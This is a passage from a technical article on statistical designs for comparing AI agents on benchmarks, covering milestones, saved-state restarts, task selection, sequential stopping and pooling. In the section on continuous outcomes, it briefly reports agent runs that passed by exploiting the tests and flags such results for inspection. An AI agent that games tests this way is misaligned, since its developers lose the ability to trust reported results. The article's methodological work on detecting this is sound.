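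Partial credit can also reward work that is worthless on its own. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong account but passes the other nine of ten checks, the customer gains nothing from those nine. When a change to an agent raises its partial-credit score but not its rate of completed tasks, the developer has to decide which measure matters.

When a language model does the grading, partial credit also depends on which model is used. In benchmarks that *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes, up to one in six verdicts changed when the same model graded the same work again. These changes largely averaged out, but switching between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as grader accounted for 11 to 24% of the variation in scores. The switch shifted scores overall but didn't change the agents' ranking. Someone who changes graders between two tests could easily mistake that shift for a one-point improvement.

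### Milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, needed to estimate success rates on dangerous tasks that agents almost never complete. When no full attempt succeeded, they divided the task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplied the milestones' success rates.

If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 10% of the time, its true success rate is 1%, and 100 full attempts have a 37% chance of producing no successes. Most of those attempts fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. Testing each milestone separately with 100 runs reduces the standard error of the estimated success rate from 1.0 percentage point to about 0.43.

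The advantage is much smaller for agents that often succeed. If running ten equally hard milestones costs as much as one full attempt, the savings are the same as in the partial-credit table. At a 50% success rate, the evaluator saves 28% of the attempts, and even dividing the task into infinitely many milestones would save only 31%.

If an agent never passed a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help it. At each step, the model proposed many actions, ranked by the probability it assigned to each, and the expert chose the first useful one. The further down the list that action was, the more *bits* of help the step required, and each bit halved the estimated probability of success.

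Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten short tasks that an agent could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with the real success rates. The milestone estimates were mostly accurate when a full attempt counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the 97.5% interval missed the real rate on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were generally too low because agents had found routes to the answer that skipped the milestones.

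The expert method did worse, and its estimates were almost unrelated to the real rates. One reason is that even choosing the first action on the list counts as one bit of information, so a task with twenty trivial steps gets an estimate of at most one in a million. Højmark and colleagues concluded that for critical decisions, only repeating the whole task was reliable enough. Both studies are early work with models from 2024, and the test used only ten tasks.

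*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026), a successor paper, examines what can be concluded from a record of only failures. It reanalyses a DeepMind result in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and calculates how many tries an agent could have in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. From the forty failures, the limit is at least 169 tries at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

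The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that such tests don't check this assumption. The method is useful for ruling out a rare success, but it offers little help in deciding whether an agent's success rate has risen from 60% to 61%.

### Continuous outcomes

Some tasks produce a number that the benchmark discards. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a threshold. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found such a number in 18 of that benchmark's 89 tasks, but in none of 30 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the numbers is therefore unlikely to help with ordinary software repairs.

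They score a positive quantity *J*, such as speed, on a logarithmic scale between a baseline and a reference solution:

*s* = log(*J*/*J*<sub>base</sub>) / log(*J*<sub>ref</sub>/*J*<sub>base</sub>)

If the original program takes 100 seconds and an expert's version takes 25, an agent whose version takes 50 seconds scores 0.5, and one whose version takes 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. The score is limited to between 0 and 3 so that no single task dominates the average.

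To see whether this separates agents better, Dong and colleagues rescored existing runs from several benchmarks in three ways. The next table shows the number of statistically distinct groups with each method among the top ten models, or all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
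| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster repositories) | 36% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data science) | 11% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, a model passes a problem by matching the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, so pass/fail scores barely distinguished them. The continuous score did separate them, because nearly half the runs had beaten the median contestant, some by much more than others. Partial credit below that level made no difference. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scores already separated the leading models, and extreme values of the underlying metrics made the continuous score slightly worse.

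Raising the success threshold was not a good substitute. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner on ALE-Bench, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task.

Complete failures also need a score, and the score chosen affects the result. Dong and colleagues give 0 to any run that breaks the rules or produces invalid output, the same score as a run with no improvement. Suppose an agent fails this way in 20% of attempts and otherwise averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 97% of the variance then comes from whether the attempt failed, so the score is hardly more precise than pass or fail.

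Leaving out the failures would make the average steadier, but it would also favour an agent that takes large risks and usually breaks the program. In the first experiment of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who scored flight-delay programs on a continuous scale, 13 of 116 runs ended without a score, so an average of the scores has to ignore them. The official SWE-fficiency score has the opposite problem because it uses a harmonic mean, in which low values dominate, and it couldn't separate any of the seven models. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of valid results first and the average quality second.

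They also reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each, changing the tests only to print the quantity. The 156 runs cost about $115. Three of the models tied on pass or fail. On a portfolio-optimisation task, all the runs of those three models passed, but Claude Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' were 1.3 times as fast. Over all 13 tasks, the quantity separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass or fail. The additional separation was borderline (*p* = 0.031) and disappeared when only passing runs were compared.

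An unusually good result can also be a sign of cheating. Two of the runs passed by exploiting the tests, and both stood out in the printed quantity, like the rule-breaking runs in the flight-delay experiment. On a continuous scale, a few such runs can raise the average by more than a point, so evaluators should inspect the best results before counting them.

### The probability of the correct answer

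If a model's whole output is one short answer, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to the correct answer directly, without sampling noise. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The probability of a correct answer is then an average over every possible chain of reasoning, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. There are too many chains to list, so the evaluator has to sample them, which reintroduces sampling noise.

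Measuring the probability of the correct answer *after* each sampled chain helps only a little, because by then the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If half the chains lead to a 98% chance of the correct answer and the other half to a 2% chance, the variance is 0.23, compared with 0.25 for scoring each answer as right or wrong.

Tasks that use tools often have no single correct text either. For tasks that an agent never completed, DeepMind's last resort was to multiply the probabilities the model gave to each token of one human-written solution. The product is a lower bound on the success rate, but it is often too low to be useful. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 90% probability, the product is less than one in a billion, even though the agent might easily repair the program another way.

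The average probability per token avoids such tiny numbers and can still show whether a new version gives a reference solution a higher probability. But a model can become better at imitating the style of the solution without becoming better at finding one. The method also doesn't measure whether an agent will notice a failing test and recover. A developer could use it as an early signal that takes little compute, after checking on past versions that it rose and fell with the agentic score. Outside evaluators often can't use it, because many commercial providers don't disclose these probabilities.

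### Short tasks as stand-ins for long ones

Another way to save money is to test single steps and infer how the agent would do on the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Running every step is expensive, so the researchers estimated each model's success rate from a random subset of steps. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew, which suggests that testing a sample of steps can replace running the whole puzzle.

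That result depends on every step being the same kind of decision, and on a system that splits the work among many small agents. When a single model does the whole task, its accuracy may fall as it proceeds, as Sinha and colleagues found, and a test of first steps would miss the decline. A useful substitute for the full task needs to include late steps, with a realistic history of earlier work.

A short test also needs to include the steps where attempts go wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026) studied 47 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues that the agent could sometimes solve. They restarted the agent from many points along each attempt to measure how its chance of success changed. In 35 of the 47, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit, usually while it was still reading code. A short test that supplies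 the diagnosis and covers only the repair would miss most of what went wrong in these attempts.

Even a perfect stand-in for the whole task may save little computation. Suppose an agent completes a 69-step task half the time and the task obeys the compounding formula. A one-point gain on the whole task then corresponds to a gain of 0.03 points in the success rate of each step. Detecting that gain would take about 1.9 million single steps or 39,000 whole attempts per agent. The whole attempts would total about 2.0 million steps if each stopped at its first error. Testing single steps would still save time, because they can all run at once.

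### Restarting from saved states

On a task where an agent spends six hours on preparation and two on the final stage, repeating the whole attempt wastes time if most of the uncertainty is in the final stage. The evaluator can instead save the environment and the agent's history after six hours, and start several continuations from that point. With *m* saved states and *K* continuations from each, the estimated success rate is the share of all *mK* continuations that succeed. Its variance is

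(*V*<sub>early</sub> + *V*<sub>late</sub>/*K*) / *m*

where *V*<sub>early</sub> is the variance in the chance of success between saved states, and *V*<sub>late</sub> is the average variance of a single continuation. This is Miller's formula for one score, with saved states in place of tasks. Extra continuations reduce only the second term, and the estimate is unbiased if the saved states are a fair sample of the agent's own.

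Researchers already use the same idea to train agents. *BranPO* (2026) averages several continuations to judge whether an early action was good. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), *K* separate attempts use *K*(*C*<sub>p</sub> + *C*<sub>c</sub>) compute, while *K* continuations from one saved state use *C*<sub>p</sub> + *KC*<sub>c</sub>, where *C*<sub>p</sub> is the compute for the early part and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the compute for one continuation.

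Combining the two formulas shows when restarting is worthwhile. In each row of the next table, the agent's overall success rate is 50%.

| Chance of success after six hours | Continuations per saved state | Computing time saved for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every attempt | 10 | 68% |
| 80% in half the attempts, 20% in the rest | 2 | 15% |
| 95% in half the attempts, 5% in the rest | 1 | None |

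Restarting saves a lot if the outcome is still uncertain after six hours, and nothing if the early work has almost settled it. Evidence from software issues suggests the outcome is settled early. In the failed attempts that Shen and colleagues studied, the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through, and a median of six steps later that chance was very probably below 15%. They didn't restart successful attempts, whose outcomes may stay uncertain for longer.

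When success rates are very low, the evaluator can save states at several stages and multiply the success rates between them, much as in the milestone method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of this for rare outputs of language models. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) points out that saved states don't help much if the agent still rarely succeeds at the remaining stages. An agent that succeeds from a saved state only 1% of the time needs about 100 continuations to produce one success.

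Saved states can bias a comparison when an agent continues from work it didn't do. If agents A and B both continue from A's states, the test measures how well B finishes A's work and misses any advantage B has earlier in the task, such as a better diagnosis in the first hour. On one task with a true success rate of 1%, Højmark and colleagues estimated 4.3% when the agent started the second stage from a human's solution. When the agent started from its own work, the estimate was much too low, because only seven of 100 attempts had passed the first stage, all with poor solutions. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore save many states from each one.

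Restoring a state accurately is harder than copying files. *RippleCP* (2026) saves a coding agent's files and history in about 4 seconds and restores them in about 10, but it doesn't capture running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves running programs too, including a browser's memory, but it has to close network connections. Its checks also can't prove that the restored environment will behave exactly like the original.

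Another approach is to replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment. When the agent works by clicking on a screen, small differences in timing can make the replay fail, so *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retried each replay up to three times and excluded tasks where replay failed. Tasks with a simulated user also need new user replies in each continuation, as in *SecondChance* (2026), because the old replies might not fit what the agent now says.

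Shen and colleagues provide the most thorough check of restarts on a coding benchmark. They replayed every command in a fresh container and compared the output and the changed files after each step. The replay matched the original in 70 of 94 attempts, and the rest printed values that differed from one run to the next. In all five cases tested, continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as ordinary attempts, so restarting didn't seem to distort the results.

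But their goal was to find where an attempt went wrong, which took an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt. No published study appears to have tested whether restarts make a comparison between two agents more precise for the same money. Such a test would have to handle the quarter of attempts that don't replay. Dropping them would change the mix of tasks, and an agent that runs more commands with unpredictable output would lose more of its attempts than the other.

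## Choosing which tasks to run and how often

An evaluator can also get more information from a fixed number of attempts by choosing which tasks to run. Another attempt at a task that an agent nearly always fails will probably fail too, so it adds little information. Some of the methods below measure the usual score more precisely, but others measure something easier instead, and the evaluator then has to make a claim about that rather than about the usual score.

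### Why middling tasks tell the most

Suppose a better agent's *log-odds* of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are higher by the same small amount δ on every task. Its success rate on a task then rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, while the standard deviation of a single attempt is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The number of attempts needed to detect the gain is therefore proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts needed, relative to a 50% task |
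|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 1 |
| 30% | 30.8% | 1.2 |
| 15% | 15.5% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 1.04% | 25 |

The same multiples apply to easy tasks, so a task with a 95% success rate is as uninformative as one with a 5% rate.

Real improvements don't always raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. If a new version of an agent learns to use a debugger, it may start solving tasks that the old version always failed. An evaluator who had dropped those tasks would miss the improvement.

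If a team chooses tasks based on the old version's results, it needs fresh attempts from both versions for the comparison, rather than reusing those results. Suppose the old version scores 60% in one run, with a σ² of 0.11, and the team gives the new version only the tasks that the old one failed. Even an identical copy of the old version would solve about 28% of them (0.11/0.40), because some of the failures were bad luck.

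### Cutting 14,000 questions to 100

Test designers have long used *item response theory* to choose informative questions for people. The theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from a table of right and wrong answers. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied it to language models. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

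*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))

where θ is the model's ability, β reflects the question's difficulty, and α describes how much the question depends on that ability. Both θ and α can be lists of numbers, one for each kind of ability.

Polo and colleagues took public results for 395 models and used three quarters of the models to estimate α and β for every question. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they sorted about 14,000 questions into 100 clusters with similar α and β and picked one question to represent each cluster. A new model answers only those 100 questions. Its answers are used to estimate θ, which predicts how it would do on the rest. The final estimate of its MMLU score combines this prediction with its score on the 100 questions, where each question is weighted by the size of its cluster.

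The estimates missed the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average, and almost never by more than 4. That was accurate enough to roughly compare the models of early 2024, whose scores were often far apart, but the average error is twice the size of a one-point improvement. If the errors for two models were independent and normally distributed, a model with a true one-point lead would get the higher estimate only about 61% of the time. Comparisons between closely related models would be more reliable, because their errors partly cancel.

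*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how well several methods of choosing benchmark questions rank pairs of models with similar scores. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing 10 questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods were right more than 90% of the time, but so was choosing questions at random. Choosing questions carefully therefore helps least when an evaluator is looking for a small difference.

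Their standard for a reliable comparison, getting the order right 80% of the time, is also much weaker than 80% power with a 5% false-positive rate. Theirs requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while the stricter standard requires 2.8. For the same true gap, meeting the stricter standard therefore takes about 11 times as many randomly chosen questions.

### The middle of an agentic benchmark

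*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simpler rule on eight agentic benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and made an evaluation 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, though *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives 2 to 3.5 times. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.99. These results exclude SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks fell within the range.

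Random subsets of the same size were less reliable. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, their rank correlation with the full benchmark ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across draws. Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, with an average correlation of 0.64, because most agents failed all of them.

For question-and-answer tests, the Hugging Face article reports much larger reductions. Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking of models. Agentic benchmarks have far fewer tasks to remove. Cutting Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks by the same factor as Polo and colleagues cut MMLU would leave less than one task.

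Preserving a ranking is also much less demanding than detecting a one-point improvement. When Ndzomga tested agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the tasks, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. Most of those pairs probably had similar scores. On a leaderboard of 20 agents, a subset of tasks could swap first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, and still order 95% of the 190 pairs correctly. A developer comparing two versions of one agent needs the correct order for just one of these adjacent pairs.

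The subsets also predicted full scores poorly for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter to make claims about absolute capability, and also argues that rankings are easier to defend because an error that shifts or stretches every score equally does not change the order. However, a scaffold that suits one model better than another can change the order.

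The filter needs results from five to ten earlier agents before it becomes useful, and it goes out of date. After a large jump in ability, new agents solve most of the tasks that used to be of medium difficulty, so the evaluator has to run the full benchmark again.

### More attempts for unstable tasks

An evaluator can keep every task and still spend most of the attempts where the results vary. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division when the variances are known. Each task should get attempts in proportion to its standard deviation:

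*n<sub>i</sub>* ∝ √(*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*))

Suppose an agent always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter, and solves each of the rest half the time. Running every task equally often wastes half the attempts on tasks whose results never change. Moving those attempts to the remaining tasks halves the variance of the score.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the variances first. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes making a few attempts at every task to measure its variability, then allocating the rest of the budget with Neyman's formula. But a task with four failures in four attempts has an estimated variance of zero, even though its true success rate could be 20%.

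*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using the results on all the tasks to estimate each task's variance. Suppose those results suggest that success rates across the tasks follow a U-shaped distribution centred on 50%. The paper's formula then gives a task with no successes in four attempts a variance of 0.075, and one with two successes a variance of 0.208. The first task still gets further attempts, but the second gets about 1.7 times as many.

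They tested the method on six language models and 18 groups of questions, using more than 8.7 million recorded answers. The table shows the score's variance as a percentage of its variance under equal allocation.

| Average attempts per question | Simple two-step method | Their method | If the success rates were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
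| 32 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

The savings are modest at the budgets most agent evaluators have. At 8 attempts per question, the method took longer than equal allocation to reach the same precision, partly because machines had to wait for the last of the early results. That wait could be longer with agents, whose attempts can last hours.

Running unstable tasks more often doesn't change the quantity measured, as long as every task keeps equal weight in the final average. Pooling all the attempts would give the unstable tasks extra weight. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, and it reduces only run-to-run noise, so it doesn't make a set of 50 tasks more representative. When some tasks cost more than others, evaluators can use a rule from survey statistics and divide each task's share of the attempts by the square root of its cost per attempt,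 so a task that costs four times as much gets half as many attempts.

Some repetition is also useful for estimating the noise. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, gave a model one attempt at each of 880 programming problems and a second attempt at a random 220 of them. When the two attempts rarely disagree, the score is precise, and their method narrows the confidence interval accordingly. For the median model, the interval was 30.6% narrower than the one from 1,100 attempts drawn at random from the same records. On recorded agent attempts, however, it was narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. Small benchmarks may be part of the reason. In artificial examples where repeated attempts always agreed, the interval with 128 tasks was 31% wider than the ordinary one, while with 512 tasks it was 34% narrower.

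According to *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), variants that preserve a coding task's meaning work like new tasks in Miller's formula, so attempting each variant once is better than attempting the same one several times. The score then measures average performance over the variants, but it still covers only the tasks they were made from.

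### Stopping once the answer is clear

If one agent turns out to be much better than another, the evaluator may not need the whole budget. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant gap produces too many false positives. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, identical agents appear different about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

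A standard correction, devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock, raises the threshold for five checks to 2.41 standard errors. To keep 80% power, the evaluator must then plan for about 23% more attempts than an ordinary test needs. If the true gain is three times as large as the one the evaluator planned for, the test stops at the first check 96% of the time, after a quarter of the attempts an ordinary test would use. If the agents are equally good, the test usually runs to the end and uses the extra 23%. Early stopping therefore saves many attempts when the gain is large, but few when the gain is the smallest the design can detect.

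An evaluator who wants to check the results after every attempt can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they have to hold at every possible stopping point. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines confidence sequences with predictions based on earlier models' results.

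Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, instead stops when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. A Bayesian result depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, so the stopping rule doesn't change it. But a Bayesian analysis doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate. A developer who stops as soon as the analysis favours the new version can still ship many useless changes.

All these methods need results to arrive in an order unrelated to success. Agents often finish easy tasks sooner, so an evaluator who checks partway through a run will see too many easy tasks. Checking only after each complete run avoids this. Pilditch also assumes that the model doesn't change during the evaluation.

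Stopping at a threshold also exaggerates the gain, because the test is most likely to stop when the better-scoring agent has been lucky. The estimated gain needs a correction before publication.

Evaluators can skip much more of some benchmarks than others. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed comparisons between agents using only part of each benchmark and allowed "undecided" as an answer. The table shows the share of tasks needed to reach the full benchmark's decision with acceptably few errors and undecided comparisons.

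| Benchmark | Which agent is better? | With a threshold of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of software issues, more than a quarter of the comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. In those comparisons, an evaluator who wanted to know which of two agents was ahead would have saved almost nothing by stopping early.

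### A cheap score alongside the real one

Sometimes a cheap measurement predicts an expensive one. A language model's grade, for instance, may mostly agree with an expert's. Replacing the expert would change what the score measures, but the evaluator can use the cheap grades as a *control variate*, a known quantity that helps cancel chance error. If *Y* is the real score and *X* the cheap one, the adjusted estimate is

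*Ȳ* − *b*(*X̄* − μ<sub>X</sub>)

where *Ȳ* and *X̄* are averages over the attempts that have both scores, μ<sub>X</sub> is the cheap score's average over a much larger set, and *b* is the slope that best predicts *Y* from *X*. If the attempts with both scores happened to get unusually high cheap grades, the formula lowers the estimate to compensate. When the evaluator knows μ<sub>X</sub> exactly, the variance falls by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and 0.9 removes 81%.

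*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses this method to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, with a language model supplying the cheap judgments. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning. Even a large bias in the cheap score doesn't change the quantity measured, because it appears in both *X̄* and μ<sub>X</sub> and cancels.

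For most agentic tasks, however, the attempt is expensive and the grading is cheap, so the evaluator needs a cheaper attempt. One option is to stop some attempts at an early milestone. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 full attempts, recording whether each reaches the milestone, and another 4,000 partial attempts that each cost a tenth as much. The total cost equals that of 1,400 full attempts, which would reduce the variance of the estimated success rate to 71% of its value with 1,000. If reaching the milestone has a correlation of 0.5 with final success, the combined design reduces the variance only to 80%, so it would be better to spend the money on 400 more full attempts. At a correlation of 0.8, the combined design reduces it to 49%. The two designs have equal variance at a correlation of about 0.6.

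Shorter tests of the same agents are much less useful in a paired comparison. They may predict which tasks are hard, but pairing already removes most of the variation caused by task difficulty. In Wang's comparison of two related coding agents, only about 3% of the variance in the paired difference came from differences between tasks. The rest came from luck on individual attempts, which a separate, shorter test can't predict.

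### Pooling tasks and benchmarks

When Shen, Li and colleagues use results on all the tasks to estimate the variance of each one, they are using a *hierarchical model*. Such a model assumes that the quantities of interest (success rates on tasks, for example, or gains on different benchmarks) come from a common distribution, and it pulls noisy estimates toward the common average. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind to evaluation results. For a single benchmark, the pooled estimate is

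*w* × (its own measured gain) + (1 − *w*) × (average gain)

where *w* is the variance of the true gains between benchmarks, divided by that variance plus the variance due to noise.

Suppose a new version of an agent gains 4, 1, 1, 0 and −1 points on five benchmarks, an average of 1 point, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If the true gains typically differ from their average by 1 point, *w* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The measured gain of 4 points becomes 1.6, and the loss of 1 point becomes a gain of 0.6. The average gain has a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 2 points for each benchmark.

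Pooling suits a developer who wants to know whether a change helped overall, but it is riskier for checking whether the change did harm somewhere. If the agent really did get worse on the fifth benchmark, the pooled estimate misses the loss because the other four improved. The estimates also depend on how much the true gains vary between benchmarks, which is hard to judge from only five.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, so a gain on the index does not correspond to a fixed number of points on any one benchmark. The index also relies on one number describing a model reasonably well. If a new version improves at coding and gets worse at office work, its score depends on which benchmarks the index includes. A combined index is more useful to a forecaster following the field than to a developer testing one change.

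Shen, Li and colleagues compared their method, which pools variance estimates across questions, with a version that estimates each question's variance separately. Pooling reduced the remaining variance from 89.6% to 87.2% at 8 attempts per question, but only from 67.0% to 66.4% at 64. Pooling helps most when each task has few attempts, as agentic tasks usually do, although the gain was small even at 8 attempts.

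### How to spend 5,000 attempts

Suppose a team has 5,000 attempts, 2,500 for each version, to compare an old and a new version of its coding agent that differ by one training change. Earlier runs suggest a σ² of 0.11. The team also assumes that with one run of each version, the task-sampling error is a sixth of the run-to-run error, as in Wang's comparison of related agents. This makes ω² about 0.006.

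| Tasks | Attempts at each task by each version | Minimum detectable difference on these tasks | On tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2.6 points | 2.7 points |

Five runs on 500 tasks is the sensible choice. Testing on 50 tasks would weaken any general claim, while building another 2,000 would improve its precision by only a tenth of a point. The team should alternate between the two versions on the same machines, with the same scaffold and limits, and decide on the analysis before looking at the results.

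The next table shows how changes to this design would affect the minimum detectable difference on the 500 tasks.

| Change | Minimum detectable difference | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 points | – |
| More attempts at unstable tasks | 2.5 points | The saving matches the 12.8% that Shen, Li and colleagues measured at 8 attempts |
| A check after each run, with Pocock's correction | 2.9 points | The team may stop early |
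| All 5,000 attempts by the new version, plus 5,000 earlier ones by the old | 1.9 points | The earlier setup matches exactly |
| Only the 150 tasks of middling difficulty | Equivalent to 1.8 points | The improvement raises the log-odds equally on every task |

The last row assumes that earlier results put 150 of the 500 tasks between 30% and 70%. On those tasks alone, the smallest detectable gain is 3.9 points. That corresponds to 1.8 points on the full list if the log-odds rise evenly, but the team has only measured the 150 tasks and should limit its claim to them. A team that tests many changes against the same old version may want to reuse earlier attempts, but an unnoticed difference in setup would then bias every comparison, and an unlucky set of old attempts would make every new version look better.

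None of these designs can reliably detect a one-point gain. With five runs of each version on all 500 tasks, a true one-point gain would be statistically significant about 19% of the time. The better version would get the higher score about 86% of the time, which is good enough for choosing between them.

The standard error of the difference is about 0.94 points, so the team needs a measured lead of at least 1.8 points to conclude that the new version is better on these 500 tasks, and at least 2.0 points to conclude that it is better on tasks of this kind in general. If the lead is exactly one point, the 95% interval for the 500 tasks runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points. The team can then reasonably ship the new version and report that any loss is probably no larger than 0.8 points, but it can't claim an improvement.
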